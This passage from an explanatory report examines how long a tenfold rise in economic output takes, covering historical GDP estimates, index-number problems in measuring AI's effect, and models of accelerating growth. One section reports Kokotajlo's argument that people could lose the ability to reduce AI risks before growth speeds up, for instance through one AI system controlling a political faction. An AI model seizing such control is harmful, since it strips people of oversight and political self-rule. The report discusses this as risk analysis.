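Bolt and colleagues grade the quality of each region's data on a scale of four grades. Every region gets the top grade from 1950 on. For 1820, no region gets better than the third grade, "low quality", and most get the lowest, "estimates". The world average draws on 49 countries for 1820 and 146 for 1950. Historians know little about China's growth before 1933, its best-documented pre-war year, yet Maddison estimates that China produced a third of world output in 1820.

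For such estimates, historians start with population, work out how many people were employed in each sector, and use tax records, trade statistics, wages and crop yields to estimate what those workers produced. Coverage is best for the fastest-growing activities, such as foreign trade and railways, so the estimates may overstate growth. They may also overstate it because households used to make many things that their descendants buy. When families replace home cooking with restaurant meals, GDP rises by more than their consumption of food and service does.

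Maddison tested his income levels by projecting them forward. The historian Susan Hanley had argued that the Japanese of the 1860s were physically at least as well off as the English. Maddison replied that output per person had since risen 28-fold in Japan and sixfold in Britain. If the two countries had started with equal output per person, Japan would now be more than four times as rich as Britain, but they were about equal in 2001. The test depends on the growth rates being accurate, though Maddison considered the historical accounts of both countries to be of high quality.

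Other scholars' estimates for the same years differ widely from Maddison's. Leandro Prados put income per person in the United Kingdom in 1820 at $1,213, compared with Maddison's $1,706. He estimated past price levels from a statistical relationship found in data for 1950 to 1990. British output per person passed ten times Prados's figure ($12,130) in about 1973 and ten times Maddison's ($17,060) in about 1992, so the choice of starting value changes the time to a tenfold rise by about 19 years. The 179 years given above use a third starting value, $2,074, which is for Great Britain alone, while Maddison's includes Ireland, which was poorer. Maddison called Prados's results too shaky to be a serious challenge to his own.

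An error in the starting level shifts the date of a tenfold rise less when growth is fast at the end of the period. Suppose that world output in 1820 was 20 percent higher than Maddison thought. The tenfold level would also be 20 percent higher, and at the 4.9 percent growth of the 1950s the world would have reached it less than four years later. In an economy growing by 1.9 percent a year at the end of the period, the same error would shift the date by almost ten years. The 136-year figure for total world output is therefore more reliable than the crude data for 1820 might suggest, while the figures for single countries' output per person are less reliable.

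Errors in measuring inflation are a separate problem. Our World in Data notes doubts about British price indexes for 1908 to 1950, a period with two wartime waves of inflation and large swings in relative prices. If the indexes overstate inflation in those years, estimates of real growth are too low, and vice versa.

World totals also depend on which year's prices are used to compare countries. Maddison used 1990 prices. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* examines how the 1990 benchmark and two alternatives bias estimates of past incomes. Changing the benchmark changes each country's weight in the world total but not its growth rate, so it affects the world figures but not the 122 years for US output per person. Our World in Data handles the problem by taking World Bank levels from 1990 onward and extending them backwards with growth rates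 from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, and, before 1820, with Maddison's own. Fixed prices cause further distortions when the goods change.

Recent figures are also uncertain. Ghana's statisticians raised their estimate of the country's GDP by 62 percent in a single revision. Small economies like Ghana's barely affect the world total, but a 62 percent increase is more than a fifth of a tenfold rise on a logarithmic scale.

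### The fastest national cases

The world economy took 61 years from 1950 to grow tenfold, and several Asian economies have done so in about half that time. Japan's total output grew by 9.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and passed ten times its 1950 level in about 1981. South Korea's grew by around 9 percent a year from the early 1960s and took 26 or 27 years to rise tenfold.

China began its market reforms in 1978, and by 2004 its output was ten times as large, according to official figures. Bolt and colleagues, Maddison's successors, estimate slower growth. In their table, Chinese output per person rose 7.6-fold from 1980 to 2010 while the population grew by a little over a third, so total output took 30 years to rise tenfold. Official figures give about 25 years from the same starting year.

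| Country | Period of the tenfold rise in total GDP | Years taken | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950 to about 1981 | 31 | 7.7% |
| South Korea | early 1960s to late 1980s | 26–27 | about 9% |
| China, official figures | 1978 to 2004 | 26 | 9.3% |
| China, Bolt and colleagues | 1980 to about 2010 | 30 | 8.0% |

All three countries started far behind the leading economies. Japan's output per person was a fifth of the American level in 1950, and China's was 6 percent of it in 1980. Their firms could buy machines, license designs, hire foreign engineers and learn from other countries' mistakes, rather than having to invent steel mills, container ports or semiconductor plants themselves.

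Workers also moved from farms into factories, where each produced more. As Bolt and colleagues describe, Asian countries industrialised later than Western ones but much more quickly. South Korea had very little manufacturing in the first half of the 20th century. By the early 1990s, it had a larger share of its workers in manufacturing than any other country.

Finally, these countries consumed an unusually small part of what they produced, which left more for new factories, roads and housing. In China, household and government consumption fell from 91 percent of GDP in 1952 to 46 percent in 2010, compared with an average of 71 percent in high-income countries in 2000. People consume less today in exchange for faster growth, and China's leaders pushed this trade-off much further than most.

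None of these sources of growth can last indefinitely. Farms run out of surplus workers, a country can't invest more than it produces, and the gap to the frontier closes. Japan's income per person grew by an average of 8.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, when it reached 69 percent of the American level. By 1990 it was at 81 percent, and growth from then until 2010 averaged only 0.8 percent a year. A financial crash and an ageing population also contributed to the slowdown. China is slowing too. ABC News reports growth of 5 percent for 2025 and an IMF forecast of 4.5 percent for 2026.

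The tenfold rises in Japan, South Korea and China are good evidence of how fast a society can build factories, power stations and cities, and train people to run them, once it knows what to build. China, with a billion people, grew at 8 or 9 percent a year for a generation. But these cases are weak evidence of how fast a frontier economy can grow, because it must first develop new technology, while these countries could mostly use technology that already existed. Even with this advantage, the fastest of them took about three times as long as the nine years that a tenfold rise takes at 30 percent growth.

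The best-known case of very fast growth in an economy already at the frontier is the United States in the Second World War. freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026), which charts the Maddison Project's data for several countries, points to a particularly strong boost from the New Deal and the war. On official figures, real GDP grew by about 18 percent in 1941, 19 percent in 1942 and 17 percent in 1943. Output rose by more than 60 percent in those three years, which on a logarithmic scale is about a fifth of the way to a tenfold rise. At that pace, a tenfold rise would have taken 14 years.

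The rapid growth of the US economy during the Second World War couldn't have lasted, because much of it came from resources that the Depression had left idle. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940. Factories added shifts, women and young people entered the workforce, and the government bought the extra output, most of it weapons. Once nearly everyone who could work was working, growth slowed to about 8 percent in 1944, and output fell sharply when the war orders stopped. From 1940 to 1950, US output per person grew by 3.2 percent a year, well above the long-run average of 1.8 percent but far below the wartime peak.

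The wartime boom is evidence that a frontier economy can physically expand by 15 or 20 percent in a year. With a guaranteed buyer and unused labour, American industry reorganised very quickly. But the boom had no source of growth that could have continued after the slack was gone.

### Choosing a baseline

Estimating how many years AI would save requires a baseline, and past growth offers several that differ widely. The table compares the world with the United States, total output with output per person, and the last 25 years with roughly the last 150. The rates are approximate and combine Maddison's figures with IMF and official US data for the years since 2001.

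| Baseline | Growth, 2000–2025 | Time to a tenfold rise | Growth, 1870–2025 | Time to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, total | 3.5% | 67 years | 2.8% | 83 years |
| World, per person | 2.3% | 101 years | 1.6% | 145 years |
| United States, total | 2.1% | 111 years | 3.2% | 73 years |
| United States, per person | 1.35% | about 170 years | 1.8% | 129 years |

The times range from 67 to about 170 years, even without any disagreement about technology or AI. Using a longer history lowers the baseline growth rate for the world, because world growth picked up after 1950, but raises it for the United States, because the US workforce once grew much faster than it does now.

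Claims about gross world product are best compared with past growth in total world output. The last 25 years are the better guide to the near future, but they include China's fastest growth, which cannot happen again. For 2026, the IMF forecasts growth of 2.1 percent in advanced economies and 3.7 percent in emerging and developing ones. As poorer countries catch up with richer ones, world growth should gradually slow towards the advanced economies' rate, unless other countries, such as India with its forecast 7 percent, grow fast enough to make up for China's slowdown.

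Output per person in a frontier economy is more relevant to a claim about new technology, since it leaves out catch-up growth and population growth. The American rate for the last 25 years may be too low for this purpose, because the period includes the 2008 financial crisis and an ageing population has reduced the share of people who work. The average since 1870 is less sensitive to single events and is close to the 2 percent a year that Davidson uses for the frontier.

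Official long-run growth projections are generally lower than past averages, mainly because populations are ageing. The IMF warned in April 2025 that changing age structures would have important consequences for medium-term growth. When more people retire than start work, total output grows at the rate of growth in output per worker minus the rate at which the workforce shrinks. In Korinek and colleagues' no-AI scenario for the United States, workforce growth contributes 0.33 percentage points of the 2 percent yearly growth. If the workforce stopped growing, a tenfold rise in total output would take 139 years instead of 116, and if the workforce shrank by 0.33 percent a year, it would take 173 years.

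## Whether real GDP would record a tenfold rise

If an economy makes ten times as much of everything, its real GDP is ten times as large by any method. In practice some products grow much faster than others, and statisticians have to decide how much weight to give each one. When a single product grows far faster than the rest, the choice of weights can change the measured result by a factor of ninety.

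### From prices and quantities to real output

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) can usually calculate the quantity of each product by dividing spending on it by a price index. To get a total, it must add up quantities of unlike things.

BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) uses fruit to show how measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. Shoppers buy 10 apples and 30 oranges in the first year, and 20 of each in the second. The price of an apple rises from 20 to 25 cents, and that of an orange from 10 to 20 cents. At first-year prices, purchases rise from $5.00 to $6.00, or 20 percent. At second-year prices, they rise from $8.50 to $9.00, or about 6 percent. Neither figure is wrong, but first-year prices give more weight to the growth in apple sales because apples cost twice as much as oranges that year and only a quarter more in the second.

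Economists name the two methods after their inventors. Write p and q for each product's price and quantity, 0 and 1 for the first and last year, and Σ for a sum over all products:

Laspeyres (first-year weights): L = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche (last-year weights): P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

Fisher (their geometric mean): F = √(L × P)

For the fruit, the Fisher index gives growth of 12.7 percent. A chained index applies this formula to each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results, so each year's growth is weighted by prices from that time. BEA has featured chained indexes since 1996. Before that, it valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, which tended to understate growth before the base year and overstate it afterwards. BEA moved the base year forward about every five years, which changed the measured growth rates of past decades.

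### A service that grows a thousandfold

Suppose people spend $100 a year, $10 of it on one service. The quantity of the service grows a thousandfold while its price falls to a thousandth, so they still spend $10 on it. The price and quantity of everything else stay the same.

| Method | Calculation | Rise in real output |
|---|---|---|
| First-year weights (Laspeyres) | (90 + 10,000) / 100 | 101-fold |
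| Last-year weights (Paasche) | (90 + 10) / (90 + 0.01) | 1.1-fold |
| Direct Fisher index | √(100.9 × 1.11) | 10.6-fold |
| Chained index, in very small steps | 1,000^0.1 | 2-fold |

First-year prices date from when the service was scarce. At those prices, its last-year output is worth $10,000, which nobody would pay for that much of it. At last-year prices, the original quantity is worth one cent, so total output rises by only $9.99, from $90.01. The direct Fisher index averages the two growth measures, and its result is near ten only by coincidence.

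The chained index measures growth step by step. At every step the service accounts for 10 percent of spending, so 1 percent growth in the service adds about 0.1 percent to total output. A thousandfold rise in the service therefore roughly doubles total output, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, and a tenth of that is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

Official US growth would be close to this last figure if the change took many years. If it took ten, with the service roughly doubling each year, BEA's yearly links would multiply to 2.08. Real GDP would grow by 7.6 percent a year, and at that pace a tenfold rise would take about 32 years. If the change took three years, the links would give a threefold rise. If it all happened between one year and the next, there would be only one link, equal to the direct Fisher index of 10.6. This is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu's definition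 of explosive growth requires statisticians to sample prices often enough.

To raise total output tenfold by itself, the service would have to grow 91-fold with first-year weights, or ten-billionfold with a chained index and a constant 10 percent share of spending. With last-year weights, no amount of growth would be enough, because the total can never rise by more than a ninth.

### New and better goods since 1800

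Maddison's long historical series, which compare countries at 1990 prices, have a related problem. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison acknowledged that spending patterns had changed radically and relative prices a good deal, but he pointed to checks that used older prices. Stephen Broadberry compared British and American output since 1870 using 1937 weights and got results compatible with Maddison's. Jan Luiten van Zanden found Maddison's estimate of the gap between Java and the Netherlands in the 1820s "by and large correct".

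Goods that did not exist in the past are harder to deal with. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, De Long (1998) objected that Maddison valued past output at recent prices and made no allowance for how little people had to choose from. By that method, someone with a modern income who could buy only products that existed in 1800 would count as no worse off. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending went on kinds of goods that did not exist then. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of available goods, so he multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an additional factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary.

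The adjustment considerably shortens the time to a tenfold rise. In De Long's series without it, world output reaches ten times its 1800 level in about 1954, after 154 years. With it, output reaches that level in about 1920 and has risen a hundredfold by about 1978. Output per person reaches the tenfold level in about 1955 with the adjustment, but without it has not reached that level by 2000.

Quality change raises the same difficulty. In the best-known study of it, the Yale economist William Nordhaus measured light itself instead of counting candles and lamps. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, an average worker in 1800 had to work 5.4 hours to afford 1,000 lumen-hours, about what an 18-watt bulb gives in an hour. In 1992 it took less than half a second, a 45,000-fold fall. Conventional price indexes missed so much of this fall that they understated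 the growth of light output by a factor of 900 to 1,600, according to Nordhaus's *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1994).

An error of that size in one product may have little effect on measured GDP. If people had always spent 1 percent of their budgets on light, correcting a thousandfold error would make measured total output only 7 percent higher at the end of the two centuries. Nordhaus reached his more radical figures by assuming that other goods improved too. Conventional statistics show real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus put the true rise at 40-fold if most goods improved modestly, and at 190-fold if a larger share of goods improved as light did. At a constant pace, a tenfold rise in real wages would have taken 172 years on the conventional figures, 120 on Nordhaus's lower estimate and 84 on his higher one.

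Maddison rejected such figures. *The World Economy in very long view* (2012), a blog post on Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*, quotes his objection that a 190-fold rise would put American output per person, which was $23,169 in 1992, at $122 in 1800, well below what people need to survive. The post replies that incomes so far apart cannot be compared in this way, just as modern consumption cannot sensibly be expressed in tonnes of grain. Maddison's objection is also weaker against Nordhaus's lower estimate, a 40-fold rise, which implies $579 in 1800, above the usual subsistence figure of about $400.

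Light may also be unusual. *The Price of Nails since 1700* follows a product that has barely changed in three centuries. Nails, too, became much cheaper relative to other consumer goods, but statisticians can track the price of such a product without valuing new qualities.

Statistical agencies now correct for some quality change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which supplies most of BEA's price indexes, uses "hedonic" methods for many products. Its statisticians estimate from market data how much buyers pay for each feature, such as a computer's memory, and remove the value of any change in features from the price change. BEA has introduced similar indexes for semiconductors and software. Recent American growth figures therefore probably miss less quality improvement than those for the 19th century. But BEA concedes that no method is perfect in every situation, and AI services would be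 a hard case. If a $20 monthly subscription does ten times as much work the next year at the same price, measured real output rises only if statisticians put a value on the improvement.

### What GDP could miss about AI

Even with perfect quality adjustment, real GDP would leave out services that people use for free. In a chained index, a product's weight is its share of spending, so a free chatbot has a weight of zero in consumption however much people use it. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) discusses a partial remedy called GDP-B. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask people in surveys how much money they would accept to give up a free product, then add the answers to GDP.

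AI can also move work out of the market. Suppose someone pays an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return, then prepares the next year's return at home with a $20 AI subscription. The work still gets done, but measured purchases fall by $280 because GDP excludes what people do for themselves. Output recovers if the accountant finds other clients and the customer spends the savings. Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura have proposed an expanded GDP that includes home production, which would record the tax return in both years.

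The amount of work AI does is a poor guide to its effect on real GDP, because businesses use AI mainly to make other things. An AI system that answers a bank's customers is an input, like a baker's flour. It raises real GDP only if the bank then sells more or better services, or if the system frees people and equipment to produce something else. A law firm could have AI read a thousand times as many documents while its clients bought the same number of contracts.

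Spending can also move away from whatever AI makes cheap. Harford (2025) explains in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow* that this has happened repeatedly. As farming, manufacturing and calculation became vastly more productive, people spent a growing share of their money on healthcare, education and restaurant meals. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Harford writes that another doubling of farm productivity would barely register in GDP. If a product has a constant 1 percent share of spending, doubling its output adds only 0.7 percent to GDP.

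In the thousandfold example, the recorded rise in real GDP depends heavily on how spending responds. The service again starts at 10 percent of spending. The table shows results for different elasticities of substitution, meaning the percentage by which people buy more of the service, relative to other things, when its relative price falls by 1 percent.

| Extra purchases per 1 percent fall in price | Final share of spending | Rise in chained real output |
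|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 0.01 percent | 1.1-fold |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 2-fold |
| 2 percent | 78 percent | 16.5-fold |

The physical change is the same in all three rows. Real GDP rises more than tenfold only if people respond to the lower price so strongly that the service comes to take most of their spending. For this reason, Moll and Imas list continued high spending on whatever AI automates among the conditions for double-digit growth. (Scarce tasks can also limit production itself, which is a separate problem.)

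### Growth that depends on the path

Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks complete data would not solve the problem. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances, once established, grows by 1 percent a year. People are better off, since they have as much food as before and music too. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

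If the quartets then disappeared, measured output would fall further. The economy would have as much food as if nobody had invented the quartet, but a lower real GDP. Two economies can thus start with the same goods and end with the same goods, yet have different measured growth. One might pass the tenfold mark in the official statistics while the other fell short.

The problem disappears if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same proportions at every level of income. A chained index with continuously updated prices then tracks people's welfare, regardless of the order of events. But these conditions never hold exactly, because a starving person spends nearly everything on food and a rich person does not, and surveys about free products cannot correct for that.

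Trammell accepts that people in countries with higher GDP are nearly always better off, and that later decades have been more prosperous than earlier ones. But Trammell argues that, among possible futures, the better one could have slower GDP growth if AI brings many new kinds of goods whose output grows more slowly than that of the old ones. Trammell gives two reasons to expect this: researchers would have to spread their efforts over more products, and producers are slow to expand output of something still at the prototype stage. The quartet example shows only that the effect is possible. Some new goods, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than old ones, and Trammell does not measure how much new goods have held back growth so far.

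Going back to fixed weights would not help. Trammell points out that if the oceans turned into orange juice, GDP at the old prices would rise enormously, but the world would gain only free orange juice. Trammell suggests choosing a measure to suit the question. Energy use, for example, could measure how fast civilisation uses up its resources, and an index based on interest rates and the value people put on their lives could measure how well off they are.

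### GDP as a measure of what markets pay for

In the thousandfold example, a twofold rise in real GDP correctly measures the gain to people who always spend a tenth of their money on the service, though it may seem too small. Each additional unit of the service is worth less to them than the last, so they gain as much from having a thousand times as much of it as from having twice as much of everything. Low GDP growth can therefore mean that a technology has made something abundant that people did not want much more of.

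An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends GDP as an imperfect but good baseline for living standards because it correlates with many of the things it leaves out. This argument is strongest for comparisons between countries, where Trammell agrees with it, and weaker for periods when goods change quickly.

For other purposes, the market value of output is what matters, because wages, profits and most taxes come out of it. Harford notes that at 7 percent growth the budget problems of all but the most profligate governments would disappear. A free chatbot worth thousands of dollars a year to its users would not help a government in the same way, because it cannot tax that benefit or use it to repay debt. Forecasts also need to be checked against a published figure. Moll's bet on growth, for instance, is about US real GDP per person.

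Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the most important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that it could come years before gross world product speeds up. The whole economy would accelerate only after companies had designed products, built factories and displaced established competitors, and only if AI were cheaper than the workers it replaced. But a single system might be enough to control a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it added little to output.

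As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output did not start to grow much faster until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy and calls the arguments inconclusive, since growth could also speed up first. The arguments are a reason not to treat ordinary growth figures as proof that AI has changed little. They would apply equally to a perfect measure of output, so they do not cast doubt on whether GDP would eventually record a tenfold rise.

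One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that automating those tasks could well be enough to make at least one route to disaster possible. Kokotajlo prefers the market value of the leading AI projects as an earlier signal. Investors can raise that value as soon as they expect profits, while GDP rises only after the goods and services are produced.

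## Whether past acceleration points to faster growth ahead

The historical case for explosive growth does not depend on facts about AI. World output has grown faster and faster over the past 12,000 years, and if that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent a year within decades. But in the richest economies, growth per person has been fairly steady for about 150 years. Which record is the better guide depends on why growth sped up and why it stopped speeding up.

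### Twelve thousand years of tenfold rises

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) builds a series for world output starting in 10,000 BCE by multiplying estimates of world population and income per person. The table divides that series into successive tenfold rises, assuming steady growth between dates with data. The last row assumes growth of 3 percent a year after 2019.

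| Rise in world output (1990 dollars) | Dates | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion to $16 billion | 10,000 BCE to about 1500 BCE | 8,500 |
| $16 billion to $160 billion | about 1500 BCE to 1090 CE | 2,600 |
| $160 billion to $1.6 trillion | about 1090 to 1887 | 800 |
| $1.6 trillion to $16 trillion | 1887 to 1973 | 86 |
| $16 trillion to $160 trillion | 1973 to about 2045 | 72 |

The early figures are rough. Roodman set income per person in 10,000 BCE at $400 a year, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence, so nearly all the early growth is population growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the paper, quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of the early population figures. They wrote that they had not just pulled numbers out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." Roodman took the margins of error from a climate-modelling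 database. They narrow from plus or minus 100 percent in 10,000 BCE to plus or minus 25 percent in 1700.

Errors of this size do not remove the acceleration. If output in 10,000 BCE was twice Roodman's figure, the first tenfold rise took about 9,300 years instead of 8,500. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's 2021 report, Benjamin Jones gives a separate argument, from the economist Lant Pritchett, that uses no ancient data. People cannot survive below a certain income, so incomes cannot always have grown at modern rates. US output per person was $2,445 in 1870. Projecting it backwards at the long-run rate of 1.8 percent a year puts it at $400 in about 1769, and below survival level not long before that. Growth in output per person must therefore have been close to zero for most of history.

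The evidence is much weaker on whether growth sped up gradually or in a jump. One modeller, commenting on the post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, doubted that "fancy math" gives more insight into such bad data than verbal debate does.

### More people, more ideas, more output

The leading explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The loop speeds up because any number of people can use an idea at once. A second farm needs its own land, workers and ploughs, but it can use the same crop rotation as the first.

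Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Suppose people reinvest enough of this output over a generation to add one unit to every input, and that later additions grow in proportion to output. In the first generation, all four inputs double. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation adds four units to each input, which triples them, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation, which is ordinary steady growth.

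Some evidence for the loop comes from regions that could not share ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared five that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. All five began with hunter-gatherers. By 1500, their technological levels ranked in the same order as their initial populations, a match that had a one in 120 probability of occurring by chance. But Davidson, who cites the study in support of the loop, notes that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the ranking.

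The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson dates this change, the demographic transition, to about 1880 in developed countries. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. After the transition, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population.

Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising. But new ideas became harder to find, so it took ever more researchers to keep technology advancing at the same pace. Semi-endogenous growth models describe this balance. Davidson thinks it about 75 percent likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century or so. In an earlier post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he argues that the lack of acceleration since 1880 does not count against the feedback loop,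 because the loop was no longer operating.

If this account is right, growth per person should slow over this century as population growth does. The theory that explains the past acceleration therefore predicts less than 2 percent growth at the frontier, unless something other than people can supply the ideas.

Two rival explanations remain. One is that ideas became harder to find so quickly in the 20th century that the loop would have stalled anyway. Davidson tested this in several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output. The other is that growth never accelerated smoothly. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution, after which growth was higher. The data for 1500 to 1900 fit one slow step up in growth as well as they fit a smooth curve.

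The demographic explanation also has trouble explaining US growth. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in GDP per person barely changed. This does not refute the explanation, because Americans also use ideas from abroad and a growing share of workers have gone into research. But Roodman concludes that economists have no explanation for steady growth as simple as their explanation for acceleration.

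### The mathematics of growth that rises with output

The simplest way to describe the loop is to let the growth rate g depend on the level of output Y:

g = aY^b

Here a is a constant that sets the scale, and b measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. If b is zero, the growth rate stays the same as output rises, and if b is 1, it doubles whenever output doubles. At 0.55, the value Roodman prefers, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, and a tenfold rise in output multiplies it by 3.5.

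The time to a tenfold rise follows from a convenient property of this equation. When output grows at the rate aY^b, the quantity Y^(−b) falls by the same amount, ab, every year. It starts at Y0^(−b), where Y0 is today's output, and when output has risen tenfold it has fallen to 10^(−b) times that value. Dividing the total fall by the yearly fall, and writing g0 for today's growth rate, gives

T = (1 − 10^(−b)) / (b × g0)

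By the end of the first tenfold rise, the growth rate is 10^b times as high, so the next tenfold rise takes only 10^(−b) times as long. With b = 0.55, each takes 28 percent as long as the one before. The sum of all these ever-shorter periods is finite:

Time to infinite output = 1 / (b × g0)

The table starts from growth of 3 percent a year and uses Roodman's preferred value of b along with the lowest and highest of his estimates. (The formula treats growth as continuous, so steady growth takes 77 years per tenfold rise instead of 78.)

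| b | First tenfold rise | Second | Third | Infinite output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (steady growth) | 77 years | 77 years | 77 years | never |
| 0.43 | 49 years | 18 years | 7 years | 78 years |
| 0.55 | 44 years | 12 years | 3.5 years | 61 years |
| 0.63 | 41 years | 9.5 years | 2.2 years | 53 years |

The first tenfold rise in output takes between 41 and 49 years across this range of b, so it depends much less on the strength of the feedback than later tenfold rises do. With b = 0.55, output rises tenfold in 44 years, while the growth rate rises from 3 to about 11 percent. The growth rate reaches 30 percent, ten times its starting level, after 55 years, when output is 66 times its starting level.

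The 28 percent rule fits the historical series well until the 19th century. The tenfold rise that ended in about 1090 took 31 percent as long as the one before it, and so did the next. The rule then underestimates the acceleration of the industrial era, since the rise that ended in 1973 took only 11 percent as long as its predecessor. It badly overestimates the acceleration in the present rise, which looks set to take 84 percent as long as the last. The early agreement isn't independent evidence for the rule, because Roodman estimated b from the same data.

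### Roodman's model and its date for infinity

Roodman's full model adds to this equation a small rate of decay and random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward. Growth takes off by 3000 BCE in some simulated histories and still hasn't taken off by 5000 CE in others. Roodman's preferred version uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950, and gives b = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. In this version of the model, if output starts at its 2019 level, the median date at which it becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never becomes infinite is about one in 10^69.

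Those ranges apply only if the equation is right. Using annual data after 1950 moves the median date to 2073. Adding estimates for the million years before 10,000 BCE moves it to 2060 with annual data, or to 2041 with one observation per decade. But raising or lowering the ancient figures by their full margin of error shifts the preferred date by only three or four years.

The more serious problem is that the model implies much faster growth in 2019 than actually occurred. If output becomes infinite 28 years after 2019 and b is 0.55, growth in 2019 would have been 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent, but in Roodman's own data world output grew by 2.9 percent that year. Davidson notes the same mismatch and puts the growth implied by such models at about 7 percent.

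This mismatch explains the early date in Kokotajlo's *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, in which the median path reaches ten times 2019 output in about 2040. A curve with b = 0.55 that starts at 6.5 percent growth rises tenfold in 20 years, by 2039. If the same curve starts at 3 percent, the tenfold rise takes until about 2063, and output becomes infinite in about 2080 instead of 2047. About 24 years of the model's apparent reduction in the wait therefore come from starting with faster growth than the world economy has.

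The error comes from fitting one curve to the whole of history. Output has fallen further behind the curve since 1960, and the predicted date has moved later as new data came in. Kokotajlo lists the years in which the model predicts infinite output when it uses only the data available at earlier times. The predicted year is 2010 with data up to 1970, 2022 with data up to 1990, and 2038 with data up to 2010. In the 49 years after 1970, the prediction moved 37 years later.

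Roodman checked the fit in a similar way, by forecasting each observation from earlier data alone. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated paths, and the 1870 and 1913 figures were also above the 90th percentile. The figures since 1990 are all low in the simulated range. Random shocks would not produce such long runs of errors in the same direction. A statistical test rejects steady exponential growth over the full 12,000 years, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration continued after 1900.

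The equation also fits output per person much worse than total output. When Roodman fitted it to world income per person, the median path starting from 10,000 BCE became infinite before 6000 BCE. Income per person stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose within a few centuries, which looks more like a step than a smooth curve.

Davidson built a simpler model to correct for today's slow growth. It starts from recent growth of about 3.5 percent a year and changes the growth rate each time output doubles. It draws each change at random from past changes, which averaged an increase of about 40 percent per doubling, and gives more weight to recent ones. The median date for 30 percent growth is 2093, compared with 2043 or 2044 in Roodman's model. The new model gives a 10 percent chance of such growth by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never happens. Davidson doesn't take the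 exact numbers seriously, but found that a delay of several decades held up under a wide range of assumptions. The model still assumes that the old feedback is at work, so the objection that richer families stopped having more children still applies.

Nobody in this debate expects output to become infinite, and an earlier forecast shows why. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same type of curve to world population and predicted, apparently tongue in cheek, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, its growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

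Roodman treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that starts to matter as growth speeds up. For example, new ideas take time to spread, which would keep output finite but could still allow it to become enormous. The model also omits natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people would change their behaviour as resources ran down. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and could diverge from its present path in either direction.

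### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into long phases of steady growth, separated by transitions to much faster growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits such phases to estimates covering two million years, most of them De Long's. The table shows Hanson's preferred version, with doubling times converted into times to a tenfold rise.

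| Growth mode | Doubling time | Time to a tenfold rise | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 744,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 3,000 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 21 years | 2020 |

On this view, growth should be steady between transitions, so steady growth since the 19th century is little evidence against another transition. If another mode speeds growth up by as much as earlier ones did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and a tenfold rise would take one to two months. Another version of Hanson's abstract gives the new doubling time in days.

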